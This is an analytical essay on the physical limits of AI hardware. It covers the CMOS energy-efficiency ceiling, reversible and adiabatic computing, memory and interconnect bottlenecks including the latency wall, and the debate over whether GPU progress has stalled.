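A floating-point operation takes many switches, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations per joule an ideal chip could perform if it still used CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's digital chips. To get an optimistic ceiling, the paper assumes 4-bit numbers (FP4), because narrow numbers need the least circuitry.

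For the energy per switch they took a range of 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, since reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit. (They give that limit as 4×10^-21 joules, which is actually kT, not kT ln 2. In a range this wide it makes no practical difference.)

The estimate of how many switches an operation needs starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or 368 transistors in total. Rounding down to allow for clever design gives 300. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in any one clock cycle, so the lower estimate is 30 switches per operation. The upper estimate is 3,000, because real chips surround their multipliers with control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third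 is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

Efficiency is 1 divided by the product of the energy per switch and the number of switches per operation. The pessimistic ends of both ranges, 10^-18 J per switch and 3,000 switches per FLOP, give 3.3×10^14 FLOP/J. The optimistic ends, 3×10^-20 J per switch and 30 switches per FLOP, give 1.1×10^18 FLOP/J.

The optimistic end of the range looks too optimistic because 3×10^-20 joules is about 7 kT. At that level, heat would have a nearly one in a thousand chance of flipping a bit at each opportunity. With 100 kT per switch, the range shrinks to between 8×10^14 and 8×10^16 FLOP/J.

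Wires are the other large cost. The energy to charge them is their capacitance per meter, times the average length, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed one wire for every switch and used these ranges:

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 | 3,000 |
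| Wire capacitance per meter | 2×10^-11 F | 2×10^-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The pessimistic capacitance is today's value, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The wire lengths are five times the gate pitch (the distance between neighboring gates), because that ratio roughly fits the H100. The pessimistic length of 190 nm assumes a gate pitch of 38 nm, about what imec plans for 2038. The optimistic length assumes a pitch of 2.5 nm, which appears on no roadmap.

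Voltage affects the wiring formula's result more than any other quantity because it is squared. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its current when on would be only about four times its current when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Studies of real circuits found the lowest total energy near 0.2 volts.

The published range for wiring, 1.5×10^13 to 1.3×10^18 FLOP/J, contains an error, because it matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring the voltage gives 2.4×10^13 to 1.3×10^19 FLOP/J. This has little effect on the final estimate. Using the geometric midpoint of every range and adding the energy for switching gives about 9×10^15 FLOP/J with the voltage squared and 4×10^15 without, and the published result lies between them.

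Leakage is negligible in chips that use FinFETs. A chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste about a hundredth of a watt at FinFET leakage rates, compared with 520 watts at the rates of older flat transistors. Leakage would matter again if designers lowered the voltage very far.

Ho and colleagues drew random values from each term's range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and added the energies for switching and wiring. The geometric mean was 4.7×10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the range within two standard deviations, 1.6×10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/J, to bound all the computing on Earth.

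This spread measures how unsure Ho and colleagues were about their inputs, so it is only as reliable as the ranges they chose. They counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out the energy used to move data to and from memory, which raises the ceiling. They also excluded analog circuits, optical links, processing inside memory, and logic that recovers its energy, so a chip that used any of these might exceed the ceiling without proving the estimate wrong.

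### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues concluded that efficiency could improve about 207-fold over the H100. Their ceiling was for FP4, which the H100 does not offer, so they converted it to FP16. The simplest multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so a 16-bit multiplication takes (16/4)², or 16, times the work of a 4-bit one. Dividing the FP4 ceiling by 16 gives 2.9×10^14 FP16 operations per joule, compared with about 1.4×10^12 for the H100.

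If energy were proportional to the number of bits rather than to its square, the same ceiling would allow an 830-fold improvement. Mistakenly leaving out the conversion for the number of bits would give a 3,300-fold improvement.

Chips with FP4 hardware don't need the conversion. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 3.5×10^16 FP4 operations per second for training and 5×10^16 for running models. The higher figure probably includes operations that the chip skips, so the training figure is safer to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, the figure for running models is five times that of the previous generation, Blackwell, which would therefore reach 10^16. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts power use at about 1 kilowatt for Blackwell's B200 and 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin. Microsoft claims in its *Maia 200* announcement that the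 chip performs over 10^16 FP4 operations per second within 750 watts.

| Chip | Power | FP4 operations per second | FP4 operations per joule | Improvement left before 4.7×10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 1 kW | 1.0×10^16 | 1.0×10^13 | 470-fold |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.0×10^16 | 1.3×10^13 | 350-fold |
| Nvidia Rubin, training | 1.8–2.3 kW | 3.5×10^16 | 1.5–1.9×10^13 | 240- to 310-fold |
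| Nvidia Rubin, running models | 1.8–2.3 kW | 5.0×10^16 | 2.2–2.8×10^13 | 170- to 220-fold |

Three years after the estimate, at least as much room seems to be left as at the start. This is because of the factor of 16. Multiplying by it gives the H100 the equivalent of 2.3×10^13 FP4 operations per joule, more than Rubin achieves at its training rate four years later. Real chips gain less from using fewer bits than the square law implies, partly because the energy needed to move and add numbers falls only in proportion to their width. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia lists 160 exaFLOP/s in FP16 (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), 700 in FP8 and 1,400 in FP4 for training, so the gain from 16 bits to 4 is about 9-fold.

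*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of maximum efficiency. It puts the minimum for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation, which would cap efficiency at 10^13 operations per joule. But at its rated speed, Rubin uses 50 to 65 femtojoules per FP4 operation, counting the energy used by the whole chip. So 100 femtojoules cannot be the minimum for 4-bit arithmetic, though it may be a fair guide for wider formats.

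### Number formats as a one-time gain

Some of the recent progress in efficiency comes from less precise arithmetic rather than better hardware. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, rated FP8 efficiency rose roughly threefold, from 2.8×10^12 to between 7.6 and 9.7×10^12 FLOP/J. FP16 efficiency rose by only 20 to 60%, because designers gave most of the new silicon to lower-precision formats. Efficiency rose five- to sevenfold when each chip is measured in its lowest-precision format, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin.

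This source of growth will soon run out. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible. If each doubled efficiency, as the step from FP8 to FP4 does on Rubin, together they would quadruple it, but only for models that still work with such crude numbers. The ceiling of 4.7×10^15 already assumes FP4, so measurements of progress toward it should keep the format fixed.

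### When the trend would reach the ceiling

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. The trend slowed around 2000. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years since then, and the same figure for graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic over the fifteen years before 2023. Doubling every year and a half multiplies efficiency by about 100 in a decade, while doubling every 2.7 years multiplies it by 13. Rubin's gain over the H100 in FP8 implies a doubling every 2.3 to 2.8 years, which is no clear sign of a further slowdown in that format. In FP16, the doubling time was six years or more.

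A 240- to 310-fold improvement is about eight doublings. If each doubling takes 2.7 years, Rubin's successors would reach the estimated ceiling around 2048. Raising or lowering the ceiling by one standard deviation makes the date about six years later or earlier. The same calculation for the H100, using the factor of 207, gives 2044.

The Landauer limit itself is much further off. If each operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches and each switch uses exactly kT ln 2 of energy, a chip could perform between 10^17 and 10^19 FP4 operations per joule. The trend would reach the middle of that range around 2070, but unreliable bits would stop it long before then.

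These dates are not forecasts, because growth would probably slow before reaching the ceiling and chips may not achieve their rated peak speeds in use. Still, for a forecast ending in 2030 or 2035, the pace of efficiency improvement matters more than the ceiling. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it rises 29% a year, so power use would have to grow 1.9-fold a year for AI computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency alone had to supply that growth, it would reach the ceiling in about six years.

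### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information, but a computer does not strictly have to erase any. A NOT gate erases no information, because its input can be worked out from its output. The Toffoli gate extends this to more complicated logic. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which the gate leaves unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

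In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to carry out any computation this way. The computer runs forward and saves its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backward to return its working memory to its starting state. In principle, each step can release as little heat as the builder likes. The argument depends on cleaning up the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could seem to escape the limit, but preparing that memory would take energy.

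Reversible computing needs more memory or more steps, and usually both. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, treat a computation as a line of steps with a limited number of checkpoints, or saved copies of the machine's state. With a checkpoint for every step, a 1,024-step computation takes 2,047 moves, about twice as many as usual. With only 11 checkpoints, the machine has to keep recomputing results that it cleared to make room, and Bennett's method takes about 59,000 moves. Each extra checkpoint doubles the length of computation the machine can handle and nearly triples the number of moves.

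Each of those moves uses some energy, so a computer that never erases may use more energy than one that sometimes does. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that, for long computations, the schedule that uses the least energy repeats a block of reversible moves followed by the erasure of one checkpoint. In one of their examples, memory holds four checkpoints and an erasure uses as much energy as eight reversible moves. The best block covers four steps with nine moves and one erasure. This uses the energy of 17 moves, or 4.25 per step, compared with 9 per step if the computer erases after every step. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible move, reversibility saves no energy.

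Chips can benefit from reversible logic long before they approach the Landauer limit. When an ordinary gate charges a wire from a fixed voltage, half the energy it draws turns to heat immediately, and the other half does when the wire discharges. Adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually, keeping it close to the voltage on the wire, and then lower it gradually to recover the charge. The loss per cycle is proportional to RC/t, where R is the resistance, C the capacitance and t the time the ramp takes. But the circuit can only recover the charge smoothly if another part of it still records whether the wire is at 0 or 1. Reversible logic preserves that information. Without it, the wire has to discharge abruptly, and all its energy turns to heat. That energy is about a million times the Landauer limit, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for adiabatic circuits.

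An adiabatic chip saves energy by running more slowly. At half the clock rate, it uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley of Vaire, a reversible-computing startup founded in London, argues in an article by FirstPrinciples that this approach suits AI well, because twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work with half the power.

At present prices, buying a second chip and running both more slowly to save electricity loses money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so halving the electricity would mean spending $30,000 to save $1,500. To break even, the electricity would have to cost twice as much as the chip. Ho and colleagues think that electricity costs are becoming comparable to manufacturing costs before markups, so a company that makes its own chips would come closer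 to breaking even, but it would still lose money. The argument for running more chips slowly is much stronger where a buyer cannot get more power at any price.

Slowing down also eventually stops saving energy, because transistors leak current for as long as an operation lasts. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, calculates that the best speed for one hypothetical AI chip, given this trade-off, is 2.36 GHz. The exact figure deserves little weight, but the trade-off does limit how much energy adiabatic designs can save.

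### What engineers have built

Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by the new circuit's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, close to the Science News figure.

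This saving was achieved in working silicon, but it is small, since ordinary chips gain as much in about 16 months at the industry's usual pace. Ice River also uses a 22 nm process, many generations behind the best AI chips, and its logic consists of basic circuits such as adders and shift registers. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, Earley said that the team had put more of its effort into the resonator, the part that recycles the energy, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire as a company with a small team and seed funding that is still proving the concept.

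*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programs have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. The paper compares this history to an "infinite loop" in which each new program gets funding for much the same idea and reaches the same milestone. Critics have blamed leakage, extra area, lower throughput, complicated control and poor design tools.

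DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle has been the inductor in the power supply. A reversible chip consumes little energy, but it still needs about as much energy flowing in and out on every cycle as an ordinary chip does. The inductor has to store that energy between cycles with little loss. He proposes superconducting inductors, which hold more energy in less space. By his calculation, one layer of them would be enough for a chip that controls quantum computers and dissipates at most 165 milliwatts. An AI chip like the B200 would need hundreds of layers. His proposal therefore supports using reversible logic in small, very cold circuits but gives little hope of using it in data centers soon.

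Superconducting logic comes closest to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that dissipated only 24 kT per junction. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit at −269°C. The Landauer limit is about 71 times lower at that temperature than at 300 K, but a refrigerator has to move the heat to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules of work for every joule of heat it removed, which exactly cancels the advantage of the lower limit. Real refrigerators use considerably more. Cold circuits can still use less energy than today's chips, because today's chips are so far above the limit.

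Other proposals have not been built. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes computing with the spins of single electrons, the same hardware that some groups use for quantum computing. Using energy-loss figures assumed for an existing device, he calculates that each gate would dissipate about 100 times the Landauer limit at 4 K. With better but plausible figures, a gate could dissipate less than the limit.

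Vaire states on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. If the usual trend continues, ordinary chips will become nearly 50 times as efficient in that time and still be below the estimated ceiling for CMOS efficiency. Reversible chips therefore have to compete with a technology that is still improving, and they start out about 1.4 times as efficient as an old version of it.

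## How fast data can move between memory, chips and machines

A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrives as fast as the chip can process it. In much of today's AI work, data arrives more slowly than that, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for its own memory or for other chips.

### Waiting for memory

A large model has billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They need far more space than the static memory on a computing chip provides, so they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it. According to *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), Nvidia's H100 is rated to perform 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but to move only 3.35×10^12 bytes a second to and from HBM. To compute at full speed, it has to perform about 600 operations for every byte it moves.

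The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved to or from memory. On an H100, memory bandwidth limits the speed of computations below 600 operations per byte, and the chip's processing speed limits those above it.

To generate one token, an H100 running a model with 50 billion 8-bit parameters has to fetch all 50 gigabytes from memory. It multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, so it does only two operations per byte. The chip could do all 100 billion operations in 0.05 milliseconds, but fetching the parameters takes 15 milliseconds. It therefore produces 67 tokens a second and uses 0.3% of its rated computing speed.

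The remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip then fetches each parameter once and uses it for a whole batch of tokens:

| Tokens generated at once | Operations per byte | Time per step | Tokens per second | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 ms | 67 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 60 | 15 ms | 2,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 600 | 15 ms | 20,000 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 150 ms | 20,000 | 100% |

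These numbers are optimistic because they leave out the key-value cache, the model's record of the conversation so far. The chip has to read this cache for every new token, and each user has a different one, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per user. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, puts the cache at around 100,000 tokens per request for the reasoning models of 2025. A model also has to generate an answer's tokens in order, one at a time, or perhaps four at a time if it predicts several ahead and checks them together.

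A chip therefore has no single speed at running models. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a benchmark that plots total output against the delay for each user, across different chips and software.

Training makes better use of a chip's capacity for arithmetic, because the developer has all the text in advance and can process thousands of tokens together. Most of the work is multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so larger matrices have higher arithmetic intensity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the matrices need about 900 rows for an H100's memory to keep up with its arithmetic.

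The minimum arithmetic intensity needed to keep an eight-chip Nvidia server busy roughly doubled between the V100 and the H100, two generations later, because 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 7.9-fold while memory bandwidth rose only 3.7-fold. Memory makers are also short of capacity, which limits how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a chip designer can buy. Some engineers want to avoid moving data between memory and processor by computing inside the memory.

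### The energy of moving a bit

Moving data takes energy as well as time. Charging one millimeter of wire at present-day wire capacitance and 0.6 volts takes roughly 7×10^-14 joules, according to the wiring formula in Ho and colleagues' estimate of chip efficiency. An H100 at its rated speed uses 3.5×10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation, about the energy needed to move one bit 5 millimeters.

The H100 is about 28 millimeters across. Sending an 8-bit number from one side to the other takes up to 1.6×10^-11 joules, enough energy for 46 operations. Designers avoid most of this energy use by keeping data close to the circuits that use it, which is easier when each number is used many times.

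The chip's 700-watt power rating limits how much energy HBM can use per bit. If all that power went into moving data at the full 3.35×10^12 bytes a second, each bit would take 2.6×10^-11 joules, the energy of 75 operations. The actual figure must be lower, since the chip also needs power for everything else. Sending a bit between chips over a plain one-meter wire would take 7×10^-11 joules, the energy of about 200 operations. Actual links should use less, because they run on smaller voltage swings or, over longer distances, send light through glass fiber.

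### Splitting one training run across many chips

The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the groups combine the changes they want to make to the parameters.
- Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips, which have to combine their partial results after each multiplication.
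- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers of the model, and each chip passes its output to the next.
- Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It puts different groups of parameters, called experts, on different chips.

Developers usually combine several ways of splitting work across chips, because each becomes inefficient if pushed too far. A pipeline, for example, leaves later chips idle until the first results reach them. If the developer cuts a batch into m pieces and sends them through p stages, a simple schedule wastes (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With 10 stages and 30 pieces, it wastes 23%. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they still need many pieces, and small pieces have low arithmetic intensity.

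The underlying difficulty is that spreading the same training run over more chips cuts each chip's arithmetic by a larger proportion than the data it has to send. Each chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a three-dimensional block whose volume is the number of operations and whose surface area is the amount of data to move. With more chips, each block is smaller and has more surface for its volume.

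The links also get slower with distance. Inside a server, eight H100s communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, while traffic between servers usually uses a slower network called InfiniBand. A short message over InfiniBand takes about a microsecond. Light travels about 200 meters through glass fiber in that time, so the speed of light accounts for only part of the delay within one building. Between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, light's travel time alone adds 5 milliseconds each way.

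### The latency wall

More chips can provide more memory bandwidth and more links, but they cannot remove the delays between operations that must happen in order. Training involves many such operations. Each training step processes a batch of text, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, and adjusts them before the next batch begins. Within each batch, every layer needs the output of the one before.

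Each training step uses a sample of text, called a batch, to estimate which way to adjust the parameters. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so training takes fewer steps. Past what researchers call the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that more text hardly improves it or reduces the number of steps.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how large a training run these delays allow. The starting point is a product:

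least training time = delay per layer × number of layers × (training tokens ÷ batch size)

The calculation starts from measurements of existing hardware. On an A100, Nvidia's chip before the H100, a matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it is. Combining results among the eight chips of a server takes another 9.2 microseconds, for a total of 13.7. Each layer of a standard model needs four multiplications in a row, and training goes through every layer twice, once forward and once backward, so the minimum delay per layer is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.

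Epoch AI then assumed 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens, 20 training tokens for each parameter, and a number of layers that grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. The largest model that could finish training in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6×10^31 FLOP to train. Training would use 14 quadrillion tokens in about 230 million steps, so each step could last only a tenth of a second. At 120 microseconds per layer, that leaves time for about 850 layers.

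Such a model would not fit in one server, and messages between servers take longer. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7×10^30 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, it put the limit between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, at least 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived the wall from a simplified model with only two multiplications per layer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and 20N tokens needs 120N² FLOP. Solving for the largest N that can finish in time gives:

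largest run = 120 × [(batch size ÷ number of layers) × training time ÷ (80 × delay per multiplication)]²

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a three-month training run and a delay of 9 microseconds, the result is 2×10^31 FLOP. This is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's first estimate, partly by luck. Epoch AI used a batch 15 times as large and a training run three times as long, but its 8.5 times as many layers and more than three times the delay per layer almost offset the larger batch and longer run.

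Because of the square, halving the delay or doubling the batch allows a run four times as large. An error in either input is also squared, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their estimate to be accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### When data movement starts to slow training

Training would become inefficient well before it became impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of different sizes to find how much computation a training run can use before utilization, the share of a chip's rated operations that it actually performs, falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For a three-month run on H100s, this threshold was about 2×10^28 FLOP for ordinary (dense) models and 7×10^28 for sparse ones. For dense models on the older A100, it was slightly higher, at 3×10^28, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its memory and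 links.

If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, as it has since 2010, a developer starting from Grok 4's level in mid-2025 would reach 2×10^28 FLOP in early 2028 and the latency wall, at 2×10^31 FLOP, around 2033.

Growth could continue past the first threshold, where bandwidth becomes the constraint. Doubling the number of chips would still get the work done 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. At the latency wall, adding chips no longer makes the work faster.

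The simulation leaves out chip failures and assumes that every expert in a sparse model gets an equal share of the tokens, so real clusters should do somewhat worse. But it also holds the technology fixed, and better links would help a lot:

| Change to the H100 cluster | Threshold for dense models | Threshold for sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2×10^28 FLOP | 7×10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 FLOP | 7×10^28 FLOP |
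| NVLink speed between all chips | 4×10^29 FLOP | 7×10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed everywhere and delays cut tenfold | 5×10^31 FLOP | 1×10^32 FLOP |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9×10^31 FLOP | 6×10^32 FLOP |

Faster links and shorter delays help far more together than separately. Present technology may not allow delays to be cut by much more than a factor of ten, since they would then be only several times longer than a single memory access.

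Batch size matters even more, and nobody outside the large AI companies knows much about it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it grows with roughly the cube root, which would move the threshold for dense models from 2×10^28 to 3×10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that "rather optimistic", partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than is optimal for their size. Epoch AI's calculation uses a batch of 60 million tokens, which people speculate is the size GPT-4 used. If that is right, and such batches are efficient, the simple formula puts the latency wall 225 times higher than it would with a batch of 4 million tokens.

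Money may run out before data movement limits training. At September 2024 rental prices, a training run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

The main hardware change since 2024 is that NVLink connects larger groups of chips, with 72 in Nvidia's Blackwell systems instead of eight. Chips like the H100 in groups of 72 would reach the threshold for dense models between the table's first and third rows, at 2×10^28 to 4×10^29 FLOP. Blackwell chips also compute faster, which offsets part of the gain from larger groups.

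Larger groups of chips bring a more immediate benefit when running models. They have more memory for long conversations, and they can split the work of reading parameters. Reading the 50 gigabytes in the earlier example takes 15 milliseconds on one H100, but only 0.2 milliseconds when divided among 72. But if the model has 100 layers and each needs two exchanges of 9 microseconds, communication adds 1.8 milliseconds. Each token then takes about 2 milliseconds, so 72 times the memory bandwidth makes a single answer only about seven times faster. Delays between chips already matter when running models, although they are a distant concern for training.

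### The dispute over whether GPUs have stopped improving

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that hardware progress is nearly over because of the difficulty of moving data. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can. He says that computation is a physical process, though forecasters treat it as an abstract idea. A useful computation has to bring data to one place and combine it there. Smaller transistors make combining data more efficient but help much less with moving it. A chip's larger caches, for instance, use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower because they are farther away. In his view, a designer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data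 fast enough.

He concludes from this that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he claims, designers have added features that can be added only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He also predicts that better ways of connecting chips within a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027. Each improvement in AI requires exponentially more compute, which exponentially better chips used to offset. Without them, developers' costs grow exponentially too, and he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

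Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the hardware's capacity, and running models often uses less than 10%. He expects better software and 4-bit training to bring the next tenfold gain. He also thinks today's models are poor evidence of what today's hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. The two debated these points in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

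Dettmers is right about memory, as the gap between the H100's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth shows. He overstates the cost of moving data when he writes that it rises with the square of distance. The delay along a plain wire does rise that way, but chipmakers place amplifiers along long wires to make the delay roughly proportional to length. The energy is proportional to length in either case.

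His claim about 2018 doesn't fit the 49% annual rise in performance per dollar that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. Lower precision may explain part of that rise. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency improved much less in 16-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, which supports his point about one-time gains. But a developer who already used 8-bit numbers on the H100 gets the full 8-bit improvement without losing any precision.

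In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and links between chips, had grown faster than computing capacity alone. This finding is the best test of Dettmers's argument about data movement, because agent capacity should have grown more slowly if memory and links were holding back progress. It does not refute his date for the end of rack-level gains, since he expected them to continue through 2026. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra NVL576 system for 2027, and in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects customers to install most of these machines only in 2029. If Nesov is right, rack-level gains will keep reaching users after Dettmers expected them to end.

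Fu's figure of 20% utilization for training leaves room for at most a fivefold gain, which is less than two years' worth at the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity. A tenfold gain would require both perfect utilization and a doubling from switching to 4-bit arithmetic. The switch has begun for running models. In 2026, SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek V4 mostly in its native format, which stores the experts in 4 bits and another part of the model in 8. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, goes much further than Fu. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he claims that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, though this is his opinion rather than a measured result.

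Low utilization when running models is weaker evidence for Fu than it looks, because Dettmers's argument would predict the single-digit percentages Fu cites. In the earlier example, an H100 generating ten tokens at once uses about 3% of its rated arithmetic while its memory runs at full speed. Software can help by forming larger batches or storing numbers in fewer bits, but the chip still can't compute on data that hasn't arrived.

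Fu's claim about the delay between hardware and models has better support. According to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, linked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in 72-chip systems, and said 400,000 GPUs were coming next. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and profits from such announcements, so these numbers need independent confirmation. But Blackwell dates from 2024, so one of the strongest models of 2026 came out about two years after its chip generation began.

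The one or two years that Dettmers gives scaling will end between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was wrong. Growth in sales of AI computing capacity has not clearly slowed since 2024, and the calculated limits on data movement leave room for training runs about 40 times the size of Grok 4's before efficiency drops. He gives no calculation of his own to show why scaling should become physically infeasible sooner. If models lag their chips by two years, models trained on 2027 hardware will still be coming out in 2029, even if chips stop improving when he expects.

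## Whether analog computing escapes the limits of digital chips

Analog in-memory computing multiplies numbers inside the chip's memory, so the chip does not have to wait for them to arrive. Its advocates hope it will get past the limits on both data movement and energy. But it has its own limit, because the energy needed to represent a continuous quantity rises rapidly with precision.

### Multiplying with resistors

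An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a light beam, rather than by a string of bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional kind, in which the user wires together components that add, multiply and integrate so that the circuit obeys the same equation as the problem. The changing voltages then give the solution. All the components work at once, and the machine fetches no instructions from memory.

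Most of the computation on AI chips is multiplying a matrix of weights (the model's parameters) by a vector of inputs. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the input is (1, 2), the output is (4, 7), because 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 1×1 + 3×2 = 7.

A circuit can produce this with a wire for each input, a wire for each output, and a resistor at every point where an input wire crosses an output wire. Each resistor's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, represents a weight, with 10 microsiemens (μS) standing for 1. Each input wire's voltage represents an input, with 0.1 volts standing for 1.

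| | Output wire 1 | Output wire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input wire 1, at 0.1 V | 20 μS passes 2 μA | 10 μS passes 1 μA |
| Input wire 2, at 0.2 V | 10 μS passes 2 μA | 30 μS passes 6 μA |
| Total current | 4 μA | 7 μA |

An analog array multiplies using Ohm's law, since current equals voltage times conductance, and adds using Kirchhoff's current law, since the currents that flow into a wire combine. Conductances can't be negative, so designers represent a negative weight as the difference between the conductances of two resistors. An array with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications in one step.

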